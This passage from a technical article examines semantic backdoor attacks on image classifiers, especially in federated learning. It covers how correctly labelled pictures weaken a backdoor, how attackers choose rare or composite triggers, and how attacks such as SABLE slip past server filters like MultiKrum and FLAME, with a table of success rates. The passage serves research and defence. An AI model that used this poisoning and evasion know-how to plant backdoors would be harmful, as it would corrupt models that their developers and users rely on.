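which is smallest when q = 50/250 = 0.2. With p poisoned pictures and c correctly labelled ones, the best value is p/(p + c). A classifier outputs the most probable label, so this one would call new green cars "car", and the success rate would be close to zero, not 20%. To succeed, the attacker needs more than half of the green cars.

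Real networks don't follow this calculation exactly. A large network can memorize the 50 false labels, which has little effect on how it classifies new green cars. It can also find another cue that separates the poisoned pictures from the correctly labelled ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 poisoned pictures show a particular car park, but only 10 of the 200 correctly labelled ones do. In the car park, 80% of green cars have the label "bird", compared with 5% elsewhere. The model may then learn to call green cars birds only in that car park, and a defender who tests it on green cars in ordinary streets would miss the backdoor.

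The experiment with tilted traffic signs fits this account. Random rotation removed the backdoor at angles where correctly labelled signs far outnumbered poisoned ones, but not at larger angles, where every sign was poisoned.

### How common the attributes are

An attacker can mislabel a larger share of the images showing an attribute when that attribute is rare in ordinary data. CIFAR-10 has only 30 green cars, so an attacker could mislabel them all. Other colours are much more common, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted 500 to 2,000 cars of a given colour in the first version of their paper. An attacker who mislabelled 50 of 1,000 such cars would leave 95% of them correctly labelled.

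*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how attackers who can change labels but not pictures should choose a trigger feature. If the feature appears in more pictures than the attacker can relabel, the pictures that keep their correct labels weaken the backdoor. If it appears in very few, the model may memorize those pictures without learning a general rule. Ideally, the attacker relabels every picture that has the feature.

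The paper doesn't test what happens when some pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels. Its trigger is an arithmetic feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right corner, with a threshold set so that exactly 5% of the training pictures exceed it. When all of those pictures were labelled as the target class, 89.9% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that naturally had the feature activated the backdoor in one convolutional network, and 62.7% did so in a vision transformer. An attacker who uses a real-world attribute, such as green cars, can't choose how common it is.

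Everyday objects also appear next to many kinds of subject. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers without anyone taking new photographs. Each object had to appear in at least 50 pictures of each of at least five classes, and each class needed another 200 pictures without the object. Many objects met these criteria, including jeans, which appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, and chain-link fences, which appear with tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes.

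The researchers rejected triggers such as hands and eyes because they appear in photographs so often that they would set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker would also find such common features hard to use, since an ordinary training set would contain thousands of correctly labelled images that show them.

Backdoors based on three Open Images objects succeeded 68% of the time on average when the pictures containing the trigger had the false label and the poisoning rate was 20%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. But the clean training pictures were chosen because they did not show the trigger object, so almost nothing contradicted the backdoor. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of contradictory examples, although it shows that they are plentiful in public data.

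Another of its results suggests that removing poisoned pictures is much less effective than adding correctly labelled ones. A detection method called spectral signatures found about 65% of the poisoned pictures, but deleting everything it flagged and retraining the model lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. The remaining poisoned pictures were still almost the only ones showing the trigger. In the green-car example, if the training data had no correctly labelled green cars, deleting 30 of the 50 poisoned pictures would still leave every remaining green car with the attacker's label.

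### Forgetting a backdoor in federated learning

Most experiments on contradictory data use federated learning, where the timing differs from ordinary training. An attacker may take part in only one round, and honest participants then continue training the model on correctly labelled data, so the question is how long the backdoor lasts.

In the 2018 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 100 participants split the CIFAR-10 training pictures between them, and the server chose ten participants at random in each round. The attacker submitted a model altered strongly enough to survive averaging with the other participants' models. For all three semantic triggers (green cars, racing stripes and striped walls), the backdoor's success rate rose to almost 100% at once and then declined over the next 95 rounds. A single round of mislabelling pictures, without altering the model in this way, did not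 plant a backdoor.

The backdoor triggered by a striped wall lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars. The researchers suggest that green cars resemble the honest participants' pictures more closely, so later training overwrites that backdoor sooner. They graph the decline for each trigger but don't say exactly how many rounds each backdoor lasted. The success rate also dipped soon after the attack and then recovered, so a defender who tested the model during the dip could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

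The setup behind these results favoured the attacker, who had every picture with the trigger feature. The researchers write that the attack still succeeds when honest participants have similar features in their data, but that the backdoor fades faster. The first version of the paper came closer to testing this, because it used common car colours and honest participants had correctly labelled cars of the same colour. The backdoor lasted almost 100 rounds but faded faster than one in a model that predicts the next word of a sentence. The researchers attributed this to the correctly labelled cars, although the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

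Ordinary pictures of cars may also erase the backdoor, even if they don't show the trigger. Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, planted a striped-wall backdoor with seven poisoned pictures, then removed one class at a time from the honest participants' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without pictures of cars and disappeared sooner without pictures of birds, the target class. Removing other classes made little difference.

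They explain that the network processes a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car. Training it to label ordinary cars "car" therefore also makes it more likely to give the poisoned cars that label. The same would apply to cars stamped with a patch, so this weakness isn't specific to semantic triggers.

Forgetting, a simpler cause than the backdoor, may explain part of the effect. A network no longer trained on cars may stop predicting "car" and classify cars as something else, including "bird". Similarly, a network no longer trained on birds may stop predicting "bird". Measuring how often the model classified ordinary cars as birds would show how much of the difference was due to the backdoor.

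An attacker can also weaken the contradiction by giving the network a better way to tell the two groups apart. Dai and Li trained the network to represent poisoned pictures less like their original class and more like the target class, which made backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long as those from earlier methods.

### Sharing the trigger pictures with honest participants

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested this most directly, by giving honest participants some of the trigger pictures with their correct labels. In one of its five tasks, the attacker wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes "truck". The other tasks involved handwritten sevens, people in traditional dress and two kinds of text.

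The researchers compared attacks in which honest participants held none, half or 90% of the trigger examples. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as that share grew, but it was still "relatively strong" when honest participants held half. The paper gives the success rates only in graphs, without exact figures.

In federated learning, fifty correctly labelled planes may have less influence on the model than fifty mislabelled ones, so equal numbers may not produce a tie. The attacker can choose how often the trigger appears in each batch of its own training data, while an honest participant's few planes are mixed with hundreds of other pictures. The server also has to select an honest participant with such planes before those pictures can affect the model.

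Another experiment suggests that correctly labelled pictures have to match the trigger closely to remove the backdoor. One honest participant out of 90 had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW, labelled "airplane". The attacker again labelled Southwest planes "truck". With no defence, the model learned to recognize WOW planes, but it also learned the backdoor. The researchers weren't testing the WOW pictures as a defence and report no comparison without them, so the pictures may still have weakened the backdoor somewhat.

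### When the server rejects unusual updates

A server can reject updates that differ from the rest to keep an attacker out, but this can also exclude the data that would correct the backdoor. Krum, one such method, chooses the update closest to the others. When Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues divided the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest participants, Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. In the WOW experiment, it blocked the attacker but also rejected the honest participant, so the model recognized WOW planes poorly.

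Attackers can also adapt to such filters. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (March 2026), Herath, Zhao and Bagchi tested triggers that an image-editing model had added to photographs. Two of the eight participants were malicious. They added black sunglasses to faces and labelled the hair "black" for a hair-colour classifier. For a traffic-sign classifier, they placed a small blue cap above stop signs and labelled them as another sign.

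The researchers compared ordinary backdoor training with their own attack, SABLE, which trains the network to represent a picture differently with the trigger than without it, while keeping the malicious update close to the current shared model. The table shows attack success rates under five ways of combining updates. FedAvg averages all the updates, Trimmed Mean discards extreme values, and MultiKrum keeps several updates that lie close together. FLAME and FilterFL check specifically for signs of a backdoor.

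| Server's method | Faces, ResNet-18, ordinary | Faces, ResNet-18, SABLE | Faces, VGG-16, ordinary | Faces, VGG-16, SABLE | Signs, VGG-16, ordinary | Signs, VGG-16, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2% | 81.3% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Trimmed Mean | 80.0% | 86.5% | 84.7% | 83.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| MultiKrum | 52.1% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 94.5% | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% | 70.3% | 80.2% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
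| FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% | 57.6% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

SABLE raised attack success most under MultiKrum, by 15 to 35 percentage points, and under FilterFL on faces. FLAME limited SABLE's success to about 60% on faces with ResNet-18 but barely protected the sign classifier.

The malicious participants took part in every round, so they could renew the backdoor as fast as the honest participants' training eroded it. The table therefore shows whether a backdoor survives filtering, but not how long it lasts after the attackers leave. The 2018 results are still better evidence for that.

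The face and sign tasks probably also differ in how many honest pictures contradict the backdoor. Honest participants probably had some faces with sunglasses and correct hair labels, but almost certainly no stop signs with blue caps. With VGG-16, the network used for both tasks, the attacks did better on signs in nine of the ten comparisons, as expected if contradictory pictures weaken the attacks. The exception was ordinary backdoor training under MultiKrum, which did better on faces. However, the tasks differ in other ways too, and the paper doesn't report how many honest faces wore sunglasses. Even if one in twenty did, the 6,000 honest pictures would include only 300 of them, against 600 triggered pictures. Those with black hair wouldn't contradict the backdoor, because their correct label is also the target label.

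Herath and colleagues also write that realistic triggers make a backdoor more sensitive to pose, lighting, cropping and augmentation. They compare attacks and server methods in their experiments but don't test this claim.

### Adding correct examples on purpose

A defender who suspects that green cars are the trigger could add many correctly labelled pictures of them to the training set. If the defender can inspect the data, finding and removing the pictures of green cars labelled "bird" is simpler. Adding pictures is more useful when the data are private, as in federated learning, or when the defender has only a finished model and can train it further.

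The number of pictures needed grows with the number of poisoned ones. To reduce the attacker's share to s, the defender needs

$$c = p\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

correctly labelled examples. For 50 poisoned pictures and a share of 20%, that is 200. At a poisoning rate of 5% in a set of 50,000, it is 10,000. The defender normally doesn't know p, so it is safer to add too many.

An image-editing model could produce correctly labelled examples cheaply by adding sunglasses to ordinary faces and keeping the original labels. But the editing software might leave traces that real photographs lack. The classifier could then learn to ignore edited sunglasses and still give the target label to people wearing real ones. The drop in attack success between edited and photographed flowers suggests this risk is real. Photographs of real sunglasses, taken from many angles and in varied light, would be more reliable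 but more expensive.

The defender must also guess which attribute is the trigger. A semantic backdoor is a deliberately planted spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts a label in the training data but not in general. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* suggests using its analysis of which objects appear together to find spurious correlations. If the objects in the pictures have been labelled, the same analysis could give a defender a list of attributes to try. It wouldn't find an attribute that no one has labelled, such as a particular style of racing stripe.

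An attacker can make the trigger much harder to guess by combining attributes. Berta and colleagues describe composite backdoors, which respond only when two particular objects appear together. A smile with sunglasses could work the same way, and correctly labelled faces with just one of the two wouldn't contradict the rule. The 40 attributes marked in CelebA form 780 pairs, so collecting 200 correctly labelled examples of every pair would take up to 156,000 pictures, compared with 8,000 for the single attributes.
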